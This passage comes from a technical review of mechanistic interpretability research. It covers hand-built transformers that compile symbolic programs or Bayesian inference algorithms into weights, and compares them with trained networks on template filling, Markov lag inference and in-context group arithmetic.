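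The workspace has one cell for each token position. A cell stores the token's symbol and position, along with variables that the program fills in, including the region it belongs to (such as the example's answer), its field, and whether that field is a delimiter or a slot. A production concerns two cells, *N* and *n*. It updates *N* with information from *n*, and the two can be the same cell. Here is one from the middle of the program:

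- **Condition:** *n* is in the example's question, *N* is in the example's answer, both hold the same symbol, and the program has not yet decided what type *N* is.
- **Action:** set the type of *N* to "slot" and copy the field label of *n* to *N*.

This production gives "compiler" in the example's answer the same field label as "compiler" in the example's question. It runs on every cell in parallel. If several cells could serve as *n*, it uses the leftmost one, and if none could, it leaves *N* unchanged.

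### Finding the template

PARSE, the part of the program that analyses the prompt, first divides the prompt into regions. The first symbol marks the start of the example, and its next occurrence marks the start of the new question. Two productions then repeatedly copy the region label from each cell to the one on its right until nothing changes. Similar productions find the two answer symbols and separate the answers from the questions. Every cell now belongs to the example's question, the example's answer, the new question or the new answer, which so far contains only its opening symbol.

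PARSE next works out which words are fixed. It marks a word in the example's question as a delimiter if the same word occurs in the new question. This picks out "was" and "by", but it also picks out "a", which occurs in both "a compiler" and "a small black cat". Smolensky and colleagues describe *y* as standing for "a compiler". If one follows their productions step by step, however, the template that the program infers is slightly different:

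*x* was *V* by a *y* → *V* ( a *y* , *x* )

Both templates lead to the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which one the network used. If the new question had ended in "one small black cat", the program would have treated "a compiler" as a single slot. The inferred template therefore depends on the new question as well as on the example.

Of the remaining words in the example's answer, those that also occur in its question ("translated", "compiler", "the" and "program") belong to slots and take their field labels from the question. The brackets and the comma occur only in the answer, so they are delimiters.

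The program then has to bind the new phrases to the slots. It does this with a production that compares what follows each delimiter. "My" comes directly after the opening symbol of the new question, just as "the" did in the example, so it gets the same label as "the". "Chased" gets the label of "translated" because both follow "was", and "small" gets the label of "compiler" because both follow "a". A second loop extends each label to the rest of the phrase and stops at the next delimiter. The labels are simply positions in the prompt, counting the opening symbol as 1:

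| Field label | Type | Example's question | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | slot | the program | my big dog |
| 4 | delimiter | was | was |
| 5 | slot | translated | chased |
| 6 | delimiter | by | by |
| 7 | delimiter | a | a |
| 8 | slot | compiler | small black cat |

This is variable binding, which the critics thought neural networks lacked. "My big dog" is the value of *x* because its three cells all carry label 2. PARSE finishes by marking the first word of each field and changing a flag in the last cell of the prompt, which turns off the parsing productions and turns on the generating ones.

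### Writing the answer

The second part of the program, GEN, produces one symbol at a time. It has one operation for starting a new field and another for continuing the current one.

To start a field, GEN finds the current field in the example's answer, reads the label of the field after it, and looks for that label in the new question. The example's answer begins with field 5, "translated", so the new answer begins with field 5 of the new question, "chased". The next field in the example's answer is the opening bracket. No field in the new question has that label, so another production copies the bracket from the example. Field 7 then supplies "a", and field 8 supplies its first word, "small".

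The phrase that starts with "small" is not finished, so GEN switches to the other operation. It finds "small" in the new question and copies the next word, "black", then repeats this to get "cat". Smolensky and colleagues point out that an induction head does the same thing. Starting a new field is a more abstract operation, since "compiler" and "small black cat" share no words and are connected only by their label.

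After "cat", the next word in the new question is outside the region, so GEN returns to the example's answer. The next items there are the comma, field 2 (which supplies "my big dog"), and the closing bracket. The complete output is "chased ( a small black cat , my big dog )".

### From productions to weights

Two compilers turn the program into a network. The first rewrites each production as instructions for what a layer's queries, keys and values should contain, and the second converts these instructions into matrices. Each production becomes one layer with a single attention head.

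In the residual stream, every variable has its own block of numbers, called a register. A register has one entry for each value the variable can take, with a 1 for the current value and 0 everywhere else. A layer can therefore copy a variable from one register to another with just an identity matrix in the right place, and it can write a constant using its bias, a fixed vector that it adds.

The condition of a production becomes query-key matching. Consider the step from "small" to "black". The query at the newly generated "small" specifies five things:

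- the parsing flag is off;
- the cell to copy from is in the new question;
- the word before that cell is "small";
- that preceding word has field label 8;
- the cell is not the first in its field.

The keys contain the corresponding values for each cell, and the dot product of query and key counts how many of the five agree. The cell with "black" in the new question agrees on all five and scores 5/5. The cell with "big" agrees on the flag, on the region and on not being first, so it scores 3/5. Attention goes only to a perfect match:

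$$\alpha(N)=\min\left\{\,n:\ \frac{q_N\cdot k_n}{m_N}=1\,\right\}$$

Here *m* is the number of variables the query specifies, and the minimum selects the leftmost match if there are several. This attention head gives "big" no weight, whereas an ordinary one would give it some.

The action becomes the value vector, which the layer writes into the residual stream:

$$o_N=\text{norm}\left(i_N+2\,v_n\right)$$

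Before this step, the symbol register of cell *N* has a 1 in the entry for "small". The value vector adds a 2 in the entry for "black". The normalisation then sets the largest entry in each register to 1 and the others to 0, so "black" replaces "small". If the value vector is empty for a register, that register keeps its old value. After the last layer, the cell's whole state, apart from its position, becomes the starting state of the next cell, and "black" is the next word of the output.

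### Differences from a standard transformer

Smolensky and colleagues call their network a Discrete-Attention-only Transformer and describe its changes to the usual design as modest. Several of these changes greatly affect how easy the network is to explain.

An explanation of a trained induction head has to account for the weight it puts on partial matches. The new network puts no weight on them because it matches exactly. It also has no MLPs to explain and only one head per layer, so two heads never write to the residual stream at once. The normalisation restores every register to a clean value after each layer, so small errors don't build up.

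Other changes give the network abilities that GPT-style models lack. Some groups of layers repeat until nothing changes, so the amount of computation depends on the prompt. In the parsing stage, cells in the example can attend forwards to the new question, which is how the program identifies "was" as fixed. A GPT-style model can attend only backwards and would have to make the comparison later in the prompt.

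During generation, the network also passes the full state of each cell to the next one, which therefore receives the word along with its slot label. A standard language model passes on only the chosen token. After producing "small", it would have to infer again that this word belongs to the slot *y*, from information stored at earlier positions.

The network is therefore evidence about a close variant of the standard transformer. Smolensky and colleagues suggest that a low-temperature softmax, which puts nearly all its weight on the best match, could replace exact attention. They have not built a version that also removes the loops, the forward attention and the passing of full states.

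### Accuracy and size

The network gave the right answer on all nine prompts the researchers wrote by hand, with tasks such as turning active sentences into passive ones and rewriting "x => y" as "y or not x". It also scored 100% on 1,000 prompts from each of four test sets. One set had slots and phrases of ordinary size. The other three had, respectively, symbols unfamiliar to the trained models used for comparison, phrases of seven symbols, and templates with seven slots.

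Perfect accuracy mainly confirms that the hand-written program and the compilers contain no mistakes. The same researchers wrote the task's rules and the program, and each production relies on at least one of those rules. The network can fail predictably on inputs that break them. Suppose the example stays the same but the new question is "program code was copied by one engineer". "Program" now occurs in both questions, so PARSE marks it as fixed, and "program code" no longer fits the slot *x*. The productions then output "copied ( one engineer , the program )", in which "the program" comes from the example and "code" has disappeared.

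The ban on repeated symbols is also restrictive. To test cross-multiplication of fractions, Smolensky and colleagues had to use different symbols for each pair of brackets and each division sign. The task does not include nested templates, but they report preliminary work on an extension that would handle nested functions such as "swap ( twice ( a b ) , swap ( c , d ) )".

Their appendix lists 31 productions, 24 for parsing and seven for generation, although the main text refers to 29. In the default version, the residual stream has 41 registers of 96 entries each, or 3,936 numbers per position. Each layer has three square matrices of that width, so 31 layers contain about 1.4 billion entries, almost all of them zero.

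This explanation is nearly complete by the standards researchers apply to trained networks. Every layer corresponds to one production, and every nonzero weight comes from an instruction in the compiled program. The 31 productions are also far shorter than the list of weights. The explanation doesn't need to cover why training produced the mechanism, because the transformer was not trained.

The designers also know which program they compiled, whereas nobody has this kind of knowledge about a trained network. Someone given only this transformer's weights might well find other algorithms that pass the same tests, just as Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for their small XOR networks.

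### The argument that PSL is Turing-complete

Smolensky and colleagues prove that PSL is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation that a computer can perform. The proof addresses the concern that a program for filling templates might be a special case with little relevance to transformers in general.

The proof shows how to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. The machine follows a table of rules such as "in state 0, if the symbol is B, write X, change to state 1 and move right". In the PSL version, each cell is a square of the tape and stores a symbol, the machine's current state, and a marker for whether the head is there.

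Five productions carry out each entry in the table. The first writes X and the new state in the cell where the head is, and changes the marker to "R" for a move to the right. The second applies to a cell whose left-hand neighbour is marked "R", and moves the head there. The third does the same for moves to the left. The fourth erases the old marker, and the fifth copies the new state to every cell. The productions run in a loop until none applies. Every computable function can be computed by a Turing machine, so it can also be written as a PSL program and compiled into a network.

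A second construction puts the table of instructions in the prompt instead of the weights. One production looks up the entry that matches the current state and symbol, so the same five-layer loop can run any program. This is a form of in-context learning in which the prompt specifies the entire computation.

Both proofs use loops and forward attention, so they do not transfer directly to a standard language model. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape, whereas any one compiled network has a fixed number of cells. Even without these limits, such proofs concern programs that somebody could write, and training might never find them. Smolensky and colleagues say explicitly that they address computability, not learnability, and repeat this in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. The short NeurIPS abstract, where the phrase "100% mechanistically-explainable" appears, omits this caveat.

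### Whether trained transformers work this way

Smolensky and colleagues write that if these mechanisms "prove to be at work in trained language models", that would be "a vindication of symbolic theory". They leave it to later work to determine whether trained models use these mechanisms.

They did test trained models on the task, giving 100 prompts to each of twelve language models in September and October 2024. GPT-4 did best, with 75%, and the smallest model scored 5%. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but GPT-4's errors are still informative. Its accuracy rose to 96% with four examples instead of one, and to 88% when the symbols were English words. A single example already determines the answer, and the hand-built network treats all symbols alike, so neither change should help a model that reliably runs the same program. GPT-4 also had much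 more trouble with extra slots than with longer phrases, scoring 23% on templates with ten slots and 89% on phrases of ten symbols.

The researchers also trained six kinds of network from scratch on about 280,000 prompts. Two were GPT-style transformers with six layers and one attention head per layer, and one had no MLPs. The table compares them with the hand-built network, which needed no training.

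| Network | Ordinary prompts | New symbols | Seven-symbol phrases | Seven slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained, with MLPs | 99.97% | 0.7% | 69% | 22% |
| Trained, without MLPs | 99.9% | 0.7% | 71% | 33% |

The model without MLPs did about as well as the one with them, or better, so the hand-built network's lack of MLPs is not an obvious objection to it as a model of how transformers do this task. The results with new symbols are a more serious problem. During training, the networks had seen those symbols only in prompts that copied a single symbol, and they failed almost completely when the same symbols appeared in templates. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that the networks learned something tied to particular symbols rather than an abstract pattern. This is fairly strong evidence that these small transformers did not learn the hand-written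 program, whose copying steps work identically for every symbol.

Transformers handled longer phrases and more slots better than the other architectures did. Smolensky and colleagues consider this consistent with something in the transformer's design helping with templates. The result only weakly supports their particular mechanism, because many other mechanisms would also give transformers an advantage.

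The design makes precise predictions about trained models. For each of the 29 productions counted in the main text, some attention head should attend to the same positions as the production does. For each production, some head's inputs, queries, keys and values should also match those of the hand-built layer after a linear transformation, which gives another 116 hypotheses. All the words of a phrase should also share a component somewhere in the residual stream, as the words of "my big dog" share label 2.

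These hypotheses could hold for a trained network even if it has no separate registers. Smolensky and colleagues show that the same algorithm works when every variable is spread across all the numbers in the residual stream, as long as the directions for different variables stay perpendicular. They also do not expect a trained model to use a whole layer for each production, since the trained transformers handled ordinary prompts with six layers. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the hypotheses harder to refute, because a failed search might have looked in the wrong directions.

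The paper proposes a method for these tests but does not run them. The method fits a hidden vector as a sum of variable-value pairs, then replaces one pair and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Soulos and colleagues had already used it on a recurrent network that translates commands into actions. Replacing the part of a hidden vector that stood for "twice" with the part for "thrice" changed the output to match. That network was not a transformer, and it had learned its task through its weights.

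The closest evidence that Smolensky and colleagues offer from a trained language model comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023). Their prompts stated where two people lived and then asked about one of them. The model attached an identifier to each fact by adding the same kind of vector to the person and the place, in a part of the residual stream reserved for identifiers. Smolensky and colleagues compare these identifiers to their own region labels. The finding supports the design's use of a shared label for things that belong together, but it does not test the productions or the steps by which the program works out which words are fixed. More direct evidence has to come from examining the internals of trained models, as Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* and as *In-Context Algebra* (2025) does for transformers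 trained on variables without fixed meanings. Another approach is to recover a program from trained weights, which researchers have tried with relatives of RASP, an earlier programming language for transformers.

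## Constructed algorithms for hidden statistical structure, compared with trained models

Smolensky and colleagues built a network by hand and left the comparison with trained models to later work. When the hidden structure is statistical, researchers often build the network and make the comparison in the same paper. They define a source of data with a hidden variable, derive a good algorithm for inferring it, and write transformer weights that carry out the algorithm. Then they train a transformer on data from the same source and check whether its predictions and internals resemble those of the hand-written one. One example was enough to settle the answer with templates, but in these tasks each token is just somewhat more likely under some structures than under others, so the network has to accumulate evidence over many tokens.

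### A causal graph stored in the weights

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies sequences in which the token at each position depends on the token at no more than one earlier position, called its parent. The parents form a causal graph, which is the same in every sequence, so a network can store it in its weights. The transition matrix changes with every sequence, so the network has to estimate it from the prompt. If each parent is simply the previous position, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain and an induction head solves the task. In another of the paper's graphs, each even position depends on the odd position before it, as in a list of questions and answers.

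Some studies have used a "disentangled" transformer, a design by Friedman and colleagues. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, there are no MLPs, and one attention matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices. Each block of weights therefore has an interpretable role, such as comparing two positions. Nichani and colleagues proved that this design can represent the same functions as a standard attention-only transformer. The proof does not guarantee that training leads both to the same solution, so some later studies train both.

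After training on sequences of 20 tokens, the two-layer network had large weights in only three blocks. In the first layer, the block that compares positions had become the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one position is the parent of another. The second layer matched the current token against the parent tokens that the first layer had copied, and the output block used the matches to produce the prediction. The trained network is an induction head whose first layer copies the token at the parent position, wherever that is.

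Nichani and colleagues also explained why training finds this solution. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, the gradient of the first attention layer measures how much information each pair of positions shares. A token shares at least as much information with its parent as with its grandparent, because information can be lost but not gained along a chain of dependencies. The largest entries of the gradient therefore correspond to the edges of the graph, and gradient descent strengthens attention along those edges. For graphs in which positions have several parents, they gave a construction with several attention heads and found in experiments that trained networks learn it.

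### Inferring the lag of a Markov chain

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) varied the lag between sequences instead of the transition matrix *P*, which they kept fixed. If the lag is 3, each token depends on the token three places back. The network can store *P* in its weights, but it has to infer from the prompt which of the possible lags produced the sequence.

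Their construction scores each lag on each token. It takes the probability that the lag assigns to the token and divides by the total over all the lags:

$$\tilde p_{i,k}=\frac{P(x_{i-k},x_i)}{\sum_{r}P(x_{i-r},x_i)}$$

If lags 1, 2 and 3 give the observed token probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, their scores are 0.5, 0.17 and 0.33.

1. **The first layer computes the scores.** Its attention matrix contains the logarithms of *P*. Softmax exponentiates these and normalises them, so the attention that token *i* pays to the token *k* places back is exactly the score of lag *k*. A large penalty excludes positions that do not correspond to a possible lag. The head's output also contains a copy of each score, in an entry reserved for the position it came from.
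2. **The second layer gathers the scores at the last token.** Storing them by position creates a difficulty. The score of lag 2 for token 10 and the score of lag 1 for token 9 both occupy the entry for position 8, so a head that averaged the two tokens would mix different lags. With three lags, a head can avoid this by reading every third token. At token 10, one head reads tokens 10, 7 and 4, another reads 9 and 6, and another reads 8 and 5. Consecutive lags require one head each.
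3. **The third layer chooses where to copy from.** To predict token 11, it has to copy token 10 if the lag is 1, token 9 if the lag is 2 and token 8 if the lag is 3. It puts this much attention on the candidate for lag *k*:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar p_k)}{\sum_m\exp(\beta\,\bar p_m)}$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average score of lag *k* over the sequence, and β sets how sharply the head's attention concentrates on the lag with the highest average. The output matrix then applies *P* to the copied token. This "selective" head finds its source by comparing the lags' average scores over the whole sequence, rather than by matching a token as an ordinary induction head does.

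### The proof and its limits

For each lag, the Bayes-optimal predictor multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens under that lag. The construction averages normalised scores instead, so it needs a separate proof that the true lag has the highest average. In a long sequence the averages approach their expected values, so it is enough to show that the true lag has the highest expected value.

With two lags this takes one line. Let *p* be the distribution of the next token given the token at the true lag, and *q* the distribution that the matrix would give from the token at the wrong lag. Since *p* and *q* both sum to 1, the expected lead of the true lag is

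$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p(x)-q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}=\frac12\sum_x\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is never negative. D'Angelo and colleagues also prove the case in which the tokens at the candidate lags are independent of one another. For lags in general they checked the claim numerically and left the proof open. Where the claim holds with a strict lead, a long sequence and a large β make the construction choose the same lag as maximum likelihood, the rule of picking whichever lag makes the sequence most probable. The exact Bayesian average also settles on that lag.

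This shows that the construction works, but any sensible scoring rule would eventually find the right lag. The rules differ on short prompts. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 under lag A, and 0.3 each under lag B. The average scores are 0.511 for A and 0.489 for B, and with β = 100, the value in the constructed networks, A gets a weight of 0.90. The products are 0.0081 for A and 0.027 for B, so with equal priors the exact posterior probability of A is only 0.23. Under Bayes' rule, one very improbable token can almost rule out a lag, but in the construction it can lower the lag's score by at most one point.

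### Trained networks that select a lag

D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer transformers, both disentangled and standard, on sequences of 128 tokens from a five-token vocabulary. They measured how far each network's predictions were from the true next-token probabilities. With enough heads in the second layer, both kinds of trained network matched the construction, which in turn matched maximum likelihood. Two-layer networks failed with every arrangement of heads tested, and adding layers beyond three did not help. This is some evidence that the computation has three stages, but it does not show what those stages are.

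In networks trained on lags 3, 5 and 7, the first and third layers attended to nearly the same positions as the construction did, and first-layer attention followed the logarithms of *P*. The second layer's attention had a similar diagonal pattern but a somewhat different structure. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the difference to the many valid ways of collecting the scores.

Other results suggest that the trained networks' second layer differs from the construction's in more than layout. With three lags and a single second-layer head, the construction can use only about 42 of the 125 tokens that carry evidence. Trained networks with one head did better, using a method the researchers call "elusive and non-interpretable". A standard transformer with 64 numbers per position also matched the best performance on the 128-token sequences. The construction reserves an entry for each of the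 128 positions, so this network must store the scores in another way. The account of the trained networks therefore does not fully explain how they combine the evidence.

With two lags, the trained networks were closer to the exact Bayesian average than to maximum likelihood on short sequences. Selecting only the leading lag cannot explain this, because it ignores how uncertain the choice is.

### Exact posterior weights from several examples

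A network can also compute the exact posterior if it adds up the logarithms before applying softmax. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-layer construction that does this. Each prompt contains several short sequences that share one causal graph, followed by a new sequence to predict. The graph changes from prompt to prompt, and each token's parent can be any earlier position. With ten positions there are 362,880 possible graphs, but the network can infer each position's parent separately.

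In the first layer, each head copies the token at the current position from one of the example sequences. The second layer then compares these copies with the copies held at each candidate parent. For every example, it adds the log-probability of the current token given the candidate's token. Softmax turns the totals into

$$P(\text{parent}=h'\mid\text{examples})=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_l\log\pi(x^l_h\mid x^l_{h'})\right)}{\sum_{h''}\exp\left(\sum_l\log\pi(x^l_h\mid x^l_{h''})\right)}$$

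where *l* runs over the examples and π is the transition matrix. This is the exact posterior when all candidates are equally likely beforehand. If A and B from the earlier example were two candidate parents and the three tokens came from three examples, A would get 0.23. The selective induction head gives 0.90 because its first layer normalises each token's evidence before the later layers add it up.

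Wei and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer network with ten examples and ten first-layer heads. Its second layer attended mainly to the true parents, and its weights had the block structure that the construction requires. Three of the heads degenerated, so the trained network probably used fewer than ten examples. The researchers chose the form of the construction after looking at trained weights, so the resemblance is not an independent prediction. The proof that weights of this form compute the posterior is still informative.

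### Several lags at once

The selective induction head has to find a single lag. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion study a harder case in which the lag can change at every token. The source is a mixture of transition distributions, a model that Raftery introduced in 1985. For each token, the source draws a lag *g* with probability λ*₍g₎*, then draws the token from the row of a transition matrix π for the token *g* places back. Summing over the unseen choice of lag gives

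$$P(y_t\mid \text{earlier tokens},\lambda)=\sum_{g=1}^{m}\lambda_g\,\pi(y_{t-g},y_t)$$

where *m* is the number of lags. Every sequence uses the same π but has its own weights λ, drawn so that all combinations are equally likely. The network can store π and has to infer λ.

With five tokens and four lags, the model has 23 free parameters, whereas a full fourth-order Markov chain has 2,500 because it needs a separate next-token distribution for every possible four-token history. D'Angelo and Flammarion suggest that language models may similarly store simple statistics in their weights and use the context to decide which earlier words matter.

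The Bayes-optimal prediction replaces each λ*₍g₎* with its posterior mean. If the lags behind each token were visible, the network could count how often each occurred and add one to each count. They are hidden, so the exact formula uses the expected counts:

$$\hat\lambda_g=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[\text{number of tokens produced by lag }g]}{m+n}$$

for *n* observed tokens. The expectation runs over every way of assigning lags to tokens. With four lags and 60 tokens there are 4⁶⁰ assignments, so in their experiments the researchers estimated the mean by random sampling.

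### One step of mirror descent

Instead of computing the exact mean, a network can start with equal weights and adjust them to make the sequence more probable. Ordinary gradient steps could make a weight negative or stop the weights from adding up to 1. Mirror descent, in the form used here, multiplies each weight by an exponential and rescales:

$$\lambda_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{\lambda_g\,\exp(\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_g)}{\sum_h\lambda_h\,\exp(\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_h)}$$

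Here ℓ is the log-probability of the sequence and η is the step size.

Take two lags that assign 0.9 and 0.3 to the one observed token, with λ = (0.5, 0.5). The token's probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the gradient is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for the first lag and 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for the second. With a step size of 1/3, the first lag gets

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{0.167}}\approx 0.583$$

The first lag produced the token with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, which is also its expected count. The exact posterior mean is therefore (1 + 0.75) / (2 + 1), or about 0.583, which differs from the earlier value only in the fourth decimal place.

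D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that this closeness holds generally when evidence is weak. With a step size of 1/(*m* + 1), one step agrees with the posterior mean to first order, so the two respond identically to a very small gradient. The proof approximates the log-probability by a straight line around the equal weights. The agreement fails as evidence accumulates. If the same observation occurs ten times, the exact mean is 0.875, but a single step of size 1/3 gives 0.966, and a step of about 0.195 would be needed to match the mean. They also derived a stability condition under which the step size should shrink in proportion to the length of the sequence.

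Taking many steps does not solve the problem either, because the steps converge to the maximum-likelihood weights. After a single observation with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, these weights are already 1 and 0. Stopping early keeps them from becoming this extreme. In the experiments, a few steps came considerably closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor on long sequences than one step did, but running the algorithm to convergence made the predictions worse.

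### The three-layer implementation

The construction uses the same first-layer calculation as the selective induction head but stores the results by lag instead of by position. This makes the second layer much simpler.

- **Layer 1** attends to the last *m* tokens in proportion to the probability each gives the current token. In the example the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. D'Angelo and Flammarion call these "responsibilities", and they are the same quantities as the normalised scores for lags. The head writes each one into an entry reserved for its lag, so responsibilities for the same lag always line up.
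- **Layer 2** attends equally to every token from position *m* + 1 onwards and averages their responsibilities. A single head is enough because averaging no longer mixes different lags.
- **Layer 3** multiplies the average responsibility of each lag by β and applies softmax. Its attention weights are the estimate of λ. It uses them to combine the tokens at the candidate positions, and the output matrix applies π to the combination.

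With one observed token, the step size of 1/3 corresponds to β = 2/3. The third layer's scores are 0.5 and 0.167, and softmax gives 0.583 as before. For longer sequences, the averaging in the second layer divides the total by the number of tokens, so the step size shrinks, as it should in theory.

The third layer uses the same formula as the selective induction head. It selects a single lag when β is large, while a moderate β makes it estimate how often the source uses each lag.

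### Comparisons with trained networks

D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks with one head per layer, again in disentangled and standard versions, on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. They used three, four or five lags and compared three aspects of the network.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Predictions | Both trained versions matched the construction and one-step mirror descent at the lengths tested. All were close to the Bayes-optimal predictor on short sequences and worse than it on long ones. |
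| Attention maps | Strong and weak attention fell in closely corresponding places in the trained and constructed networks. |
| Transition matrix | After softmax, the first-layer attention matrix of the trained disentangled network resembled the true π. |

The most informative result on predictions is that the trained networks and one-step mirror descent fall short of the Bayes-optimal predictor to the same degree on long sequences. If the networks had matched the Bayes-optimal predictor everywhere, the comparison would have supported any accurate method. The shared shortfall is more specific evidence for mirror descent, although another three-layer approximation might have a similar error.

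The researchers tuned β separately for each sequence length to make the construction perform as well as possible. The match therefore shows that the trained model performs as well as the best version of this formula. Reading β out of the trained third layer and comparing it with the tuned value would test the match more strictly.

The experimental conditions also suit the construction. The networks have no MLPs, and the training loss is the squared error on only the last token. The standard cross-entropy loss applies softmax to the output, which would distort the output of a network that already produces probabilities. An MLP could correct for this by computing logarithms, but the internal quantities would then be harder to read. Scoring only the last token allows the network to learn a single β, whereas scoring every position would force a compromise between short and long contexts. These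 choices are reasonable for a first test, but language models have MLPs and are trained with cross-entropy loss at every position.

Five-layer networks performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion describe this as "a performance comparison, not a convergence or optimality claim". On longer sequences the results varied between training runs, and some networks did better than two steps. There is no explicit construction for two steps, so the trained weights can't be compared with one. A second step would have to recompute the responsibilities using the updated λ, and the researchers suggest the network might reuse results from earlier layers to do this.

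### Other algorithms behind the same match

Matching outputs are only weak evidence of a matching mechanism. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2024), Pathak and colleagues gave transformers data from several possible linear relationships and found that the transformers' predictions were usually close to the optimal predictor's. The optimal predictor weights a fixed set of relationships by how well each fits the data. The transformers probably extract the same information from the prompt, but they may use a different procedure.

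Attention maps and weights rule out more. If the first layer of a network has learned π and attends only to the possible lags, the network is very unlikely to be using a table of whole histories. But expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables, can use the same responsibilities as mirror descent. It sets each new weight to the average responsibility. From equal weights, one step on the example above gives the first lag a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.583 for mirror descent. A network that took this step would need the same attention patterns in its first two layers, so the maps for those layers cannot distinguish the two algorithms.

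Only the third layer would differ, and the difference would sometimes be small. With two lags and β = 2, one-step mirror descent turns an average responsibility of 0.6 for one lag into a weight of 0.60, and 0.7 into 0.69. Expectation–maximisation leaves both values unchanged. Softmax applied to average scores fully describes what the three-layer network computes, so a single step is not enough to establish that the network performs mirror descent. Describing it as mirror descent would give a distinctive prediction if deeper networks recomputed the responsibilities and repeated the update, but the evidence from five layers does not show that they do. *Attention as Natural Gradient*, a 2026 position paper, already extends the idea to agents that infer their opponents' strategies, treating each attention layer as an implicit step.

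An attention map also does not show what the head copies, which could be a token's identity or a score. The disentangled networks limit this ambiguity by keeping separate blocks in the residual stream. In a standard transformer, the contents of those blocks can overlap, and an attention map does not show whether the second layer has passed on an average of responsibilities.

An interchange intervention could test this directly. A researcher would locate the average responsibilities in a trained network and replace (0.75, 0.25) with (0.25, 0.75) from another prompt, leaving the candidate tokens unchanged. With β = 2/3, one-step mirror descent predicts that the third layer's attention to the first lag will fall from 0.583 to 0.417, while expectation–maximisation predicts a fall from 0.75 to 0.25. If the attention did not change, the network would be storing its evidence somewhere else.

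## Dissecting transformers trained on hidden symbolic rules

When the hidden structure is a rule over symbols, several quite different methods can give the same correct answer, so researchers have to find out which of them a trained network uses. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann, Gandikota and Bau, 2025) attempts this for small transformers that do arithmetic with letters whose meanings change in every sequence.

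### Arithmetic with changing letters

The arithmetic comes from groups, which are sets with an associative operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, with 0 as the identity. Groups that wrap around like this, as hours do on a clock, are called cyclic. The symmetries of a regular polygon form a dihedral group, in which order matters. For example, rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first.

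Here is one of the paper's sequences without its repeated facts:

pf = p, ee = n, ae = f, pp = e, pn = f, pe =

The facts all fit addition modulo 5 if f is 0, p is 1, e is 2, a is 3 and n is 4, so the answer is "a". In the next sequence, p might be the identity or belong to a different group. Because no letter has a fixed meaning, this network can't store each letter as a rotation in its weights, as Schiffman's networks could with numbers.

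The main network had four layers with eight heads each. It learned from sequences of 200 facts written with 16 letters, using cyclic groups of 3 to 10 elements and dihedral groups of 6, 8 and 10 elements. One sequence could mix several groups, each with its own letters. With 200 facts, about 90% of questions have the same fact or its reverse earlier in the sequence, so a network that only copied would score well. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested questions for which neither the fact nor its reverse appeared. Given enough facts, the network was almost always right, and it did about as well on three eight-element groups absent from training.

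With enough facts, the network also did well on semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity or inverses. It did much worse on quasigroups, which need not be associative, and its accuracy on them never rose above about 50% when copying was impossible. But on quasigroup questions that elimination alone could answer, accuracy reached 100% at around 50 facts, so the network had evidently learned elimination as a rule that also works outside groups.

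### Prompts that isolate each mechanism

A network could find the "a" in the example in several ways. If the sequence also contained "ep = a", it could copy that answer on the assumption that order doesn't matter. If it contained "na = e" and "fa = a", it could use associativity:

$$p\cdot e=p\cdot(n\cdot a)=(p\cdot n)\cdot a=f\cdot a=a$$

The network can still answer "pe =" by elimination, using only the given facts. The answer has to be one of the letters that occur in facts with p or e, which are p, f, e, n and a. In a group, multiplying p by different letters always gives different results, so the facts that start with p rule out p, e and f. Multiplying different letters by e also gives different results, so "ee = n" and "ae = f" rule out n and f, which leaves a. For a question such as "fn =", the network would not need elimination, because "pf = p" means that f is the identity, so the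 answer must be n.

Todd and colleagues built a set of prompts for each method. The prompts included the facts the method needs and, unless the method was copying, left out the facts that would allow copying.

| Method | Facts the prompt must contain | Accuracy, 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | The same fact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying with the order swapped | The reversed fact | 92% | 98% | 99% |
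| Identity recognition | A fact that reveals the identity | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Elimination | All facts with the same left or right letter | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | Facts that combine to give the answer | 65% | 60% | 40% |

The network only partly learned associativity. The fall in elimination from 97% to 76% is harder to understand, because once the prompt contains the facts that rule out every wrong letter, more facts cannot make the answer less certain. So the network isn't cleanly subtracting one set from another on long prompts.

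### Interventions on the algebra network

To find the components responsible for copying, the researchers patched each attention head's output from a prompt that allowed copying into one that did not. They measured the change in the probability of the copied answer:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{patched})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{unpatched})$$

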